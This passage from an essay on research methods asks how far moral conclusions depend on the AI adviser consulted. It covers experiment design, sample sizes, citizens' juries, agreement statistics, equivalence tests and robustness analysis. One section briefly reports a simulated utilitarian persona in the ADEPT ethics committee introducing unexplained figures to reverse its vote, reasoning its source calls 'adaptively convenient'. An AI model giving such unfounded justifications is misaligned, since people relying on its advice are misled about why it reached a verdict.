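The first experiment by Lyu and colleagues followed this design, with 60 people assigned to the deontological adviser and 64 to the utilitarian one. Their second experiment included a group without an adviser, which is useful because a gap between two advisers doesn't reveal which of them moved people. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological adviser scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian adviser raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 and left deontological inclination about the same.

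Random assignment works only if the groups stay comparable. In the first experiment, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three sessions. If people who dislike an adviser's outlook are more likely to quit, the adviser will seem more persuasive than it was.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to AI advisers from different developers, had them talk through one moral question, and compared their conclusions. Three studies come close:

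- Lyu and colleagues built both advisers on one model and measured general moral inclinations, not verdicts on one question.
- Maier and colleagues used a single decision about a donation, but compared an AI adviser with a human one and with no adviser.
- *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used a single dilemma, about sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers varied whether the advice came from ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and whether it included an argument. People read a piece of advice and did not have a conversation.

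An experiment on the ventilator question could fill this gap at modest cost. Researchers would ask each participant for a verdict, randomly assign an adviser, and ask for a verdict and reasons afterwards. The starting verdict would help because it explains much of the variation in people's final verdicts. By a calculation from Maier and colleagues' results, the amount people first planned to donate accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave. Adjusting for a starting measure that predictive would let researchers recruit about a third as many people as they would otherwise need.

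People who state a number before getting advice may stick to it, which would make the advisers look less influential than they are. Maier and colleagues asked for a first number only from people who were about to receive advice, so asking may have affected the comparison with the group that received no advice. Researchers could ask a random half of each group for a first number and check whether asking changes the final answers.

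Comparing separate groups also doesn't show how many people's conclusions depend on the adviser. Suppose 70% of people favour drawing lots after talking to adviser A and 50% do after talking to adviser B. At least 20% of people would have reached a different verdict with the other adviser, but the share could be as high as 80%, if 50% would favour lots only after A, 30% only after B, and 20% after either. A crossover design, in which each person talks to both advisers, could narrow this range, but the effects of the first conversation can carry over into the second.

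### How many people the comparison needs

The usual standard for such an experiment is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. These choices correspond to the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96. To tell 70% support from 50%, with an average of 60%, the number of people needed per adviser is:

```
[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)²
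= (1.358 + 0.570)² ÷ 0.04
≈ 93
```

Comparing two advisers therefore takes 186 people. If a fifth of them might drop out, as in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers should recruit about 120 for each adviser. Comparing every pair among four advisers takes six comparisons, and each should use a stricter test, which raises the number to 144 per adviser, or 576 in all.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Distinguishing 60% support from 50% takes 388 people per adviser, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes 1,565. An experiment with 93 people per adviser that finds no significant difference may have missed an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

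If the committee member ran the experiment on his own committee of, say, twelve people, even a large difference between the groups might not be statistically significant. Suppose he gave six members one adviser and six another, and five of the first six favoured lots but only one of the second six did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

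### Groups that meet again without knowing it

A committee or jury can be as hard to reset as a person, because its members remember who argued with whom. Whiting, Blaising and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Did It Have To End This Way?*, when they studied teams that fell out so badly that the members no longer wanted to work together. They wanted to know whether the same people could have got along if the work had unfolded differently, so they reconvened the teams online without the members realising they were back with the same people.

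*My Team Will Go On* (2020), which used data from this research, describes how the researchers used pseudonyms to control the identity each member showed to the others. After a round of work, the members appeared under new names, so everyone seemed to have joined a new team. The same people worked together four to six times. Each team also had one pair of rounds in which the pseudonyms stayed the same, so the members knew they were meeting again.

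Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, applied the method to juries. They expected juries to be less consistent than individuals because a chance remark early in a discussion can sway everyone who speaks later. When they reconvened the same juries on similar cases, they found that juries were as consistent as individuals. The experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. The summary reports that juries decided the same way as before about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% when the researchers combined the views of people who had not talked to one another.

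Even with no change of adviser, the same people decided a similar case differently more than a third of the time. So if a hospital committee reached one verdict with adviser A and another with adviser B, that would be weak evidence that the advisers caused the difference. Some of the inconsistency may have been reasonable, since the cases were not identical.

Hu and colleagues found that the juries' consistency came partly from *group polarisation*, meaning here that a jury reached consensus by hardening the view its majority held at the start. Suppose eight of the twelve committee members lean toward drawing lots before they talk, and after an hour all twelve support it. If they meet again with no memory of the first meeting, the committee will probably agree on drawing lots again, because the same eight members will probably start out leaning that way.

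Deliberation can hide an adviser's influence or magnify it. Suppose eight of twelve committee members originally favoured drawing lots. If a new adviser turns one of them against it, the committee starts at 7 to 5 and may still end up unanimous for lots, so the verdict won't show the adviser's influence. If the adviser turns three of them, the committee starts at 5 to 7 and may end up unanimous against. Organisers should therefore record each member's private view after they consult the adviser but before they talk to one another.

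Pseudonyms hide who is in the group, but people still remember the arguments, which is one reason to use a new case each time. Researchers could also hide the adviser by putting different models behind identical chat windows. This would stop people from reacting to a brand, although they may still guess wrongly about what they are talking to. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only 64% of the people who discussed their donation with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, even though the researchers had truthfully told everyone what kind of adviser they had. Masking a group's identity deceives its members, so researchers should explain it to them afterwards.

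### Three citizens' juries on one question

Organisers can also put the same question to several separate groups. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) compared three citizens' juries in Scotland. A citizens' jury is a small panel of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Each jury had to agree on principles for deciding about wind farm development. The 47 jurors came from Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, which had one under consideration; and Aberfeldy, which had a large one in operation.

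Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, with the same programme and facilitators. On the first day, five witnesses presented evidence and arguments for and against wind power. On the second, the jurors deliberated. They answered questionnaires at the start and end of both days, and Thompson and colleagues combined several answers into a score for wind power and energy policy, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive). The averages were:

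| Jury | Start of day 1 | End of day 1 | Start of day 2 | End of day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (14 jurors) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (18 jurors) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

All three juries became less favourable to wind power, but by different amounts. Coldstream and Aberfeldy each fell by about 2 points and remained slightly positive, while Helensburgh fell by almost 9 and ended strongly opposed. Checking only the direction of change would make the result look robust. If the government had convened only one jury, the advice it received would have depended on which town it picked.

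Thompson and colleagues predicted the most negative views in Helensburgh, reasoning that people resist an unfamiliar change when they have had no say in it. The results fit this prediction, but there are other possible explanations. Jurors were not randomly assigned to towns. The Helensburgh jury had ten men and four women, and the recruits who failed to turn up were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy. One juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". A nearby nuclear submarine base was a major employer, and several jurors preferred nuclear power. Two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. Three juries are too few to separate these causes. To compare advisers, organisers should recruit people in one place, divide them at random into juries, and change only the adviser.

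Across all the jurors, 3.1 points of the 3.9-point fall occurred on the first day, when they heard the evidence. The evidence may have had the larger effect only because it came first, but Thompson and colleagues point to Canadian citizens' assemblies where discussion came first and the information still changed opinions most. An AI adviser's influence may likewise come largely from the facts and considerations it raises.

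The weeks between the two Saturdays matter for the crossover design. The jurors' average score changed by only 0.02 points over the break, so the wait did not return them to their original views. They were also exposed to other influences, since 88% looked for more information from the organisers' handbook, the witnesses' written answers, friends, family or the internet.

### Simulated deliberators

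A programmer can make simulated people start afresh by clearing their memory. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes in full ADEPT, the simulated ethics committee whose two panels chose the same ventilator policy with different coalitions. The scenario had 32 ventilators for 58 patients. A written file for each persona set out its core principle, the questions it asks, how it decides and which arguments it must avoid. All the personas ran on OpenAI's o3. They made opening statements, answered one another and voted in secret.

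ADEPT saves every statement, so a reader can trace why a vote changed. In the first debate, the utilitarian persona estimated that moving ventilators away from patients who were doing badly would save six to nine more people. In the second, it assigned figures to lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma, and concluded that the lottery policy was better. Zohny notes that the persona never explained where the new figures came from or why they suddenly mattered, and finds the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

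These debates show how o3 portrays a utilitarian when a lawyer joins the panel, but not what a utilitarian on a real committee would do. Zohny notes that the personas hold their theories more neatly than people do, and that they don't defer to senior colleagues or react to someone's tone of voice. The model may also lean toward policies that seem fair and uncontroversial, which could explain why both panels chose the same one. Running each debate many times would be an easy way to separate the effect of the new members from run-to-run variation.

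Some researchers have hoped that models could replace human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes this, but describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. A high correlation shows that the model ranks acts from better to worse much as people do, but not that advice that changes people's ratings would also change the model's, or by the same amount.

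Maier and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt that simulated participants can replace real ones. When ChatGPT-5.5 had to make the donation decision as if it were a participant, it gave away the whole prize every time, whereas real participants' donations varied widely. A simulated sample would have overstated the average donation threefold and shown no variation between people. Better prompts might reduce the error, but researchers would need data from real people to check.

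Simulation is still useful for rehearsal. The committee member's hospital could run hundreds of simulated debates to see which advisers seem to change the verdict, then test the two most different ones on people. It should not skip the test on people, especially if the simulated people run on the same model as one of the advisers, because that adviser's arguments might seem unusually persuasive.

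### From samples to a society

Researchers can't rerun a whole society's deliberation, so they can only test parts of the process. If a country adopts a ventilator policy after millions of people have discussed it with the same chatbot, researchers can't return those people to their earlier views and give them a different chatbot.

A health ministry could start by randomly assigning a few hundred people to different advisers. This would show whether the adviser changes what individuals conclude, but not what happens when they then argue with neighbours who used the same chatbot. If public debate strengthens the majority view, as it did in the online juries, a small shift among individuals could become a large one across the country, or vanish.

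The ministry could capture some of that discussion by convening many juries in parallel and assigning each jury a single adviser. But if each jury returns one verdict, it counts as one observation, however many members it has. Detecting a difference between 70% support under one adviser and 50% under another would take 93 juries per adviser. With 15 members each, that is 1,395 people per adviser, about as many as took part in the whole online-jury experiment. Recording each juror's private verdict as well would provide more information, though less than verdicts from the same number of people who had never met.

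The ministry could also make the decision in stages. Hospitals could start using an AI adviser in random order, so that the ministry could compare those already using it with those still waiting. Or the ministry could adopt the policy for one year and hold a second round of deliberation with a different adviser before renewing it. The second round would not be independent, because people would know about the policy and might have grown used to it, but the ministry might still find out that its conclusion depended on the adviser while it could reverse the policy.

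All of these tests work best before an adviser is in wide use. Once most people have discussed ventilators with the same chatbot, its influence will carry over when participants are assigned to a different one, and the ministry will have no record of what they thought before. The ministry should survey people's views and reasons before the chatbot becomes popular.

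## Measuring and reporting how far a conclusion depends on the adviser

After the runs, the tester uses the verdicts to estimate how much the adviser mattered. The same verdicts can give a large estimate by one measure and a small one by another.

Suppose the committee member's hospital tries the ventilator question on 120 people. The organisers randomly assign 40 of them to each of three advisers. After one conversation, each person recommends either giving priority to the patients likely to live longest or drawing lots. The invented results are:

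| Adviser | Priority by expected survival | Draw lots | Support for priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| B | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| C | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| All | 64 | 56 | 53% |

### What the group results show

A chi-square test estimates how often gaps this large would appear if the adviser made no difference. In that case, each group would have about 64 ÷ 3 = 21.3 supporters of priority and 18.7 supporters of lots. The organisers take the difference between the actual and expected count in each of the six cells, square it, divide it by the expected count, and add up the results:

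```
(2.7² + 4.7² + 7.3²) ÷ 21.3  +  (2.7² + 4.7² + 7.3²) ÷ 18.7  ≈  8.3
```

The test has 2 degrees of freedom, because the totals and any two groups' counts determine the third group's. A value of 8.3 gives *p* ≈ 0.016, so chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 1.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of adviser affected people's verdicts, but it doesn't show which adviser differs from the others or by how much.

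Support for priority differs by 30 percentage points between advisers B and C, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 51, or from 4 to 56 after allowing for the three possible comparisons. This gap is the figure to use for predicting a vote. If everyone had used B, 65% would have favoured priority, and if everyone had used C, 65% would have favoured lots.

The hospital might also want to know how much of the disagreement among its staff comes from their using different advisers. If a share *p* of one adviser's users favour priority, two of them will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 48% for A and 45.5% for B and C, or about 46% on average. If two people use different advisers, and shares *p* and *q* of those advisers' users favour priority, they will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This is 47% for A and B, 53% for A and C, and 54.5% for B and C, or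 about 52% on average. So using different advisers adds only about 5 points of disagreement, or 4 points if the organisers count only pairs of distinct participants.

The increase is small because it equals the square of the gap in support. A 30-point gap adds 0.3² = 9 points of disagreement between users of B and C, and the smaller gaps add less. The staff would disagree a lot even if they all used the same adviser, but the choice of adviser can still determine which side wins, and a hospital that looked only at the 5-point increase would miss this.

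Comparing separate groups cannot tell us exactly what share of people would have changed their verdict with another adviser. Between B and C, that share could be anything from 30% to 100%.

### Flip rates and chance-corrected agreement

The *flip rate* is the share of reruns in which the verdict changes. Suppose another 40 people consult both A and B, and the first conversation does not influence the second:

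| | Priority after B | Lots after B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority after A | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Lots after A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Ten people changed their verdict, so the flip rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. Support differs by only 5 points because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. But some of these people might have changed their minds after a second conversation with A. If 15% of people who consult A twice change their verdict, switching advisers adds about 10 points to the flip rate. With 40 people in each comparison, an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

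A flip rate depends on what the tester compares each rerun with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a model's most common verdict in three runs as the baseline, which is steadier than a single run, and left out cases in which all three differed. The flip rate also counts all changes equally. In their study, 58% of the flips caused by rewriting a post changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all, and the rest changed only how it divided the blame among the others. The committee member could count moves beyond his margin separately from moves that cross 5.

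If he has many runs with one adviser, he can also calculate their *normalised entropy*. Each possible verdict *k* has a share *p* of the runs, and *K* is the number of possible verdicts:

```
entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all verdicts) ÷ log K
```

Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs split evenly. Seven runs for lots and three for priority give 0.88. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that cases with higher entropy were more likely to flip when they rewrote the post. Their fitted model predicted flip rates of 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. The correlations were only moderate, but a tester can use a few repeat runs to spot questions whose verdicts are more likely to flip.

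*Cohen's kappa* adjusts the agreement between two advisers for the matches expected by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

In the example, 75% of people reached the same verdict with A and B. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.47. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends reading kappa in terms of disagreement, which here was 53% of the amount expected by chance.

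Kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same verdict, a problem that *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the "kappa paradox". Suppose 38 of 40 people favour lots after each adviser, and the two who favour priority after A are different from the two who favour it after B. Raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. The tester should therefore report both kappa, which is useful for comparing questions on which opinion splits differently, and raw agreement, which shows people how often the adviser would have changed their verdict.

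With three or more advisers, "agreement" needs a definition. Vanbelle and colleagues note that researchers can require everyone to agree, accept a majority, or average over all pairs. If three advisers give yes/no verdicts and each pair matches 70% of the time on average, all three match only 55% of the time.

### How much of the variation comes from the adviser

Verdicts on a 0-to-10 scale allow a finer analysis. If several people consult several advisers, with different wordings and some repeats, researchers can split the variance in their scores by source. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances from independent sources add up. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a model of this kind for AI systems that grade other systems' work. A simplified version for moral advice, with invented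 numbers, is:

| Source | Variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 50% | People bring different values to the question |
| Adviser | 1.0 | 10% | Some advisers move everyone toward lots |
| Person and adviser combined | 1.5 | 15% | The same adviser moves different people in different directions |
| Wording | 0.5 | 5% | Some versions of the question produce higher scores |
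| Run | 2.0 | 20% | The same person, adviser and wording give different scores |

The largest share of the variance doesn't affect the test because it drops out when each person is compared with themselves. The variance of the difference between two runs with the same adviser and wording is 2 × 2.0 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2 points. With different advisers, the variance is 2 × (1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0) = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the score moves by more than the 2-point margin in 32% of repeats with the same adviser and 50% of switches to another.

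*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) summarises a similar distinction by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. *Level noise* is consistent differences between judges, such as one being stricter than another, and *pattern noise* is differences in how judges respond to particular cases. Comparing only average scores will reveal that one adviser pushes everyone toward lots, but not that two advisers with the same average push different people in opposite directions.

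For the yes/no experiment with 120 people, the adviser's share of the variance is the chi-square value divided by the number of people, 8.3 ÷ 120, or about 7%. The organisers can't separate the other 93% into differences between people and differences between runs, because each person had only one conversation.

In other tasks, the choice of AI system can matter greatly. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Messing analysed how three AI judges rated 141 replies for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. These shares may differ for moral advice, so a tester needs a small pilot to measure them.

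The split also helps in choosing between more runs and more advisers. Suppose the committee member can hold only ten conversations and wants to estimate his average verdict across advisers like these. With the invented variances and fixed wording, ten runs with one adviser give an estimate with a variance of 2.5 + 2.0 ÷ 10 = 2.7. Two runs with each of five advisers reduce it to 2.5 ÷ 5 + 2.0 ÷ 10 = 0.7. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models.

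More repeats with one adviser can create false confidence, because the margin of error shrinks around that adviser's answer. Messing simulated a single AI judge that used one prompt to compare chatbots. The nominal 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Messing advises treating intervals that reflect only reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

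A tester must also decide whether to describe only the advisers tried or generalise to others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Similarly, the committee member's results describe only the advisers he picked.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

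In the ventilator experiment, A and B differ by 5 points, with *p* ≈ 0.64. With 40 people per group, the experiment could detect only a large gap, so this result doesn't show that people reach the same verdicts with either adviser. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

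To support a claim of robustness, a tester needs an *equivalence test*. The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, checks whether the data rule out a difference at least as large as the margin set beforehand, with one test for each direction. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins, and the tester can treat the conclusions as the same for practical purposes.

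Lakens gives an example about moral judgment. An early study found that people exposed to organic food judged others much more harshly. A replication with 184 people found averages of 5.25 without the exposure and 5.22 with it, on a 7-point scale. Both tests succeeded with a margin of 0.384 points, so the replication not only failed to find an effect but also gave evidence against one that large.

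Suppose the hospital decided beforehand that a 10-point gap in support would matter. The 90% interval for the gap between A and B runs from −13 to 23 points, so the result is undetermined. Lakens lists three other possible outcomes. One is that the advisers are different and not equivalent, as with B and C. With enough people, two advisers could also be equivalent with no detectable difference, or have a real difference that is too small to matter. "Adviser-robust" fits both of these last two outcomes.

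With a 10-point margin and support near 50%, the hospital would need 429 people per adviser to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the advisers' true effects were identical. That number comes from Lakens's table, and halving the margin quadruples it.

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advice had no statistically significant effect on donations. But a rough calculation from their averages and test statistic gives a 90% interval for the effect from a £9 reduction to almost no change, so the result doesn't rule out a cut of about 30%.

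If the hospital had set no margin in advance, it could still report that the data rule out a gap between A and B of more than 23 points, but no one would have chosen 23 points as the smallest difference that matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. Any margin is partly a judgment call, so the hospital can also report results for stricter and looser margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for example, tests margins of 3 and 7 points alongside its main margin of 5.

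### Adviser shopping

*Adviser shopping* means rerunning a deliberation until the wanted answer appears, then reporting that answer alone. If each run gives the wanted answer with probability *r*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ:

| Chance per run | Within 5 runs | Within 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
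| 35% | 88% | 99% |

If an adviser recommends priority only 10% of the time, someone who wants that recommendation has a 65% chance of getting it within ten tries. Similarly, a researcher who runs ten independent significance tests at the 5% level, comparing advisers that don't differ, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Someone can inflate a reported score by running the test several times and reporting only the highest result. Messing gives the expected gain from doing this as the standard deviation of a single run times the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. In the invented example, the standard deviation across both advisers and runs is √(1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0) = 2.1 points. The best of five runs with different advisers would be about 2.5 points above average, and the best of ten about 3.3 points,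 so either could turn an evenly balanced question into a clear verdict. Companies can do the same with benchmarks. Messing cites a study that found Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard before its launch and published only the top score.

Assuming that runs are independent is cautious, since a determined shopper will also reword the question, mention the answer he wants or instruct the adviser to defend it. Bertran and colleagues used confirmation-seeking analysts to show how far instructions can push results.

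Shopping for an adviser needn't be dishonest. The committee member might find one reply shallow, try another adviser, and stop when a reply seems thoughtful, which may be when it agrees with him. Reporting every run does not fully remove this bias. If an adviser favours priority 35% of the time and he keeps asking until it does, the share of his runs that favour priority will average 57%, because he often stops after one or two. He should decide how many runs to do before he starts and complete them all, even if he likes the first answer.

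### What a report should contain

An outsider who reads "I asked several AI systems and they all agreed" can't tell a careful test from adviser shopping. To judge the claim, the outsider needs:

1. **A plan fixed in advance.** It should state the question, margin, advisers, wordings, number of runs, reasons for excluding a run, and main analysis. Researchers can register it publicly, and the committee member can email it to a colleague. The plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) included a promise not to interpret a failure to find a difference as equivalence.
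2. **Every adviser and prompt tried,** including pilots and abandoned attempts, with model versions, settings and dates. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose prompts as they would code and data.
3. **Exclusions, counted separately for each adviser,** with the results before and after removing them. In Bertran and colleagues' study, the auditor rejected 18% of runs by one model and 48% by another, so a single overall rate would have hidden a large difference.
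4. **The whole distribution of outcomes,** not only the average, with the starting verdicts and reasons.

Maier and colleagues did much of this. They registered their plan and said which analyses were not in it. They explained how 600 recruits became 572 participants: 15 had technical problems, 11 could not be matched with a partner, one withdrew consent and one adviser dropped out. Eight people had entered a donation of £100 when the prize was £97, and the researchers checked that correcting this did not change the results.

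It is better to report two summary figures than one. For each published study they assessed, Gao and Xiao report the share of valid analyses that gave a result in the same direction and the share that were also statistically significant. For one study, the shares were 95% and 3%. The committee member could likewise report how many runs favoured the same policy and how many came within 2 points of his original verdict. Gao and Xiao also found that five of the ten papers explicitly claimed robustness that their own data did not support, so a reader should not accept the word "robust" without the figures.

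A report on the ventilator experiment might read:

> We randomly assigned 126 people to three AI advisers, 42 to each, after registering our question, advisers, sample size and a 10-point equivalence margin. Two people in each group quit before giving a verdict. Support for prioritizing the patients likely to live longest was 60% with adviser A, 65% with B and 35% with C (chi-square 8.3, 2 degrees of freedom, *p* = 0.016). B and C differed by 30 points (95% interval 4 to 56, adjusted for three comparisons). We could not establish whether A and B were equivalent (difference 5 points, 90% interval −13 to 23). We do not know how many individuals would have changed their verdict with another adviser, and the results apply only to the versions we used. The appendix contains every prompt, conversation, verdict and exclusion.

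Readers still have to trust that the organisers left nothing out, because anyone can open a second account and delete a conversation. Gao and Xiao reduced a similar risk by having different AI agents list the options, screen them before any results existed, run the analyses and review the work. The committee member could divide the work among colleagues in the same way.

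## Why agreement reached by different routes can count as evidence

Suppose all of the committee member's runs ended in favour of drawing lots, and he wants to treat this agreement as support for his conclusion. Whether he is justified depends on why reaching the same result by several routes should count as evidence at all. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades under the name robustness analysis.

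### Independent lies

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins asked how biologists could trust models they knew were oversimplified. He suggested studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. If the models give similar results, the results probably come from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications.

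The usual example is a model of predators and prey, which Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through. The simplest version uses the growth rate of the prey (*r*), the death rate of the predators (*m*), the rate at which predators catch prey (*a*) and the rate at which they turn captured prey into offspring (*b*). Averaged over time, the populations are:

```
predators = r ÷ a
prey      = m ÷ (a × b)
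```

A pesticide that kills both species lowers the prey's growth rate, *r*, and raises the predators' death rate, *m*. If *r* falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 40%, although the pesticide kills prey too. This result, the Volterra principle, still holds in models that limit how large the prey population can grow or how much a predator can eat. In the simplest model, the two populations also rise and fall in the same regular cycle forever, but this stops once the model includes even a slight limit on prey numbers, so the endless cycle is an artifact of the simplification.

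The philosopher William Wimsatt saw the same reasoning throughout science and thought its common theme was separating what is real from "artifacts of perspective". For example, early electron microscope images seemed to show a bag-shaped structure inside bacteria, which biologists named the mesosome. When they found that it appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, they concluded that the preparation had created it. A conversation with an adviser might similarly create a moral conclusion.

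### The objection that agreement is not observation

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models does not involve looking at the world. As Weisberg explains their argument, if a biologist knows that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply must also be true. If the biologist knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way, their agreement proves nothing, because it may only reflect something the models have in common. But biologists want the method for cases where all their models are simplified, and therefore false.

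Levins replied that observation does play a part, both in choosing the shared assumption and in testing the predictions. Weisberg replied that agreement between models helps biologists find a conditional claim: if predators and prey limit each other's numbers in a certain way, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will help the prey. Biologists can believe this claim because equations of this type have described real populations well in the past. They still need to find out whether the predators and prey in a particular lake or forest limit each other in that way.

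The committee member could reach a similar conditional conclusion. Suppose every adviser that takes fairness to mean an equal chance for each patient recommends drawing lots, whatever else it assumes. He then has good reason to think that drawing lots is fairer if fairness means an equal chance, but he hasn't learned whether fairness means that.

Sober and Orzack, together with McLoone, have since raised another objection, which Lehtinen describes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. A perfect reasoner would already know everything that follows logically from a model, and so could learn nothing from deriving it again. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know in advance which assumptions a result depends on, so finding out can reasonably change their confidence. The committee member has an easier answer, because his runs are more like experiments than derivations. Nobody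 could have deduced what he would conclude after an hour with a particular adviser. Unlike repeating a derivation, repeating a conversation also adds information, because it shows him how much his conclusion varies by chance.

### Why the routes need not be independent

Levins's word "independent" suggests that the routes should be unrelated. Wimsatt supported this by arguing that if each route misleads with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, all *n* routes mislead with probability *p*ⁿ. Three routes that each mislead 20% of the time would all mislead only 0.8% of the time.

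Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that many of the best examples of robustness analysis do not meet this requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen from other plants moved too. So did particles of inorganic material, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out a "vital force" in living matter. Almost eighty years later, Einstein explained the movement by the motion of unseen molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the long series of experiments as evidence that the molecules existed.

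These experiments were not independent of one another. They shared most of their equipment and conditions, so if something about the water had misled Brown in one, it would probably have misled him in the next. They also fail two other definitions of independence that Schupbach considers. On the first, learning the result of one experiment gives no information about the result of another. On the second, each result adds the same support whether or not we know the other. They were still the experiments Brown needed, because each one changed a possible cause of the movement.

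So the committee member needs advisers that differ in whatever he suspects produced his conclusion. They can have other things in common, and he could hardly find advisers that don't, since developers train on much of the same text. How much to discount agreement between advisers with common sources is a separate calculation.

### Support through ruling out rivals

On Schupbach's account, a new route adds support when it would probably have given a different result if a rival explanation had been true. The reasoning goes as follows:

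1. A person has reached a result by one or more routes.
2. The explanation they favour would account for the result, but so would a rival.
3. The two explanations compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting one leaves nothing for the other to explain.
4. The person finds a new route on which the favoured explanation predicts the same result and the rival predicts a different one.
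5. They try the new route and get the same result.

The favoured explanation is now more probable. It gains more if the rival was initially plausible and fitted the earlier results well, because the rival then had more probability to lose.

Suppose the committee member leaned slightly toward saving the patients likely to live longest, and his first adviser led him to favour lots. He gives a 40% probability to the explanation that the facts and his own values support lots once he thinks them through with any adviser. He gives another 40% to the explanation that the developer trained this adviser in a way that pushes people toward lots, and 20% to everything else. He then consults an adviser from a different developer. With invented figures for how likely he is to favour lots again, his probabilities change like this:

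| Explanation | Before the rerun | Chance of favouring lots again | After, if he favours lots | After, if he favours priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts and his values | 40% | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| The first developer's training | 40% | 10% | 8% | 72% |
| Something else | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose he had instead given the first adviser a new persona. The developer's training would be unchanged, so both main explanations would predict lots with 90% probability. If he favoured lots again, the first explanation would rise only from 40% to 44%. A report that said "a second adviser agreed" would make the two reruns look equally good, but this one is much weaker evidence.

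Schupbach's proof assumes that the favoured explanation makes the same result almost certain. Lehtinen objects that a modeller could be so sure only if she already believed that the change was irrelevant, in which case she would learn almost nothing. This objection seems too strong, because the certainty is conditional. The committee member could be sure that he would favour lots again *if* his values explain his conclusion, while doubting that they do. People and chatbots vary too much between runs for near-certainty to be realistic, but the reasoning also works with 90% and 10%, as the table shows.

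Lehtinen's rules require only that the person had some real doubt about whether the thing they changed mattered, and they imply that the gain is larger when the doubt was greater. This suggests that the committee member should use his first rerun to test the rival explanation he finds most plausible, even if another is easier to test.

### Matching reruns to rival explanations

The main rivals to "I would have concluded this with any adviser" each call for a different rerun:

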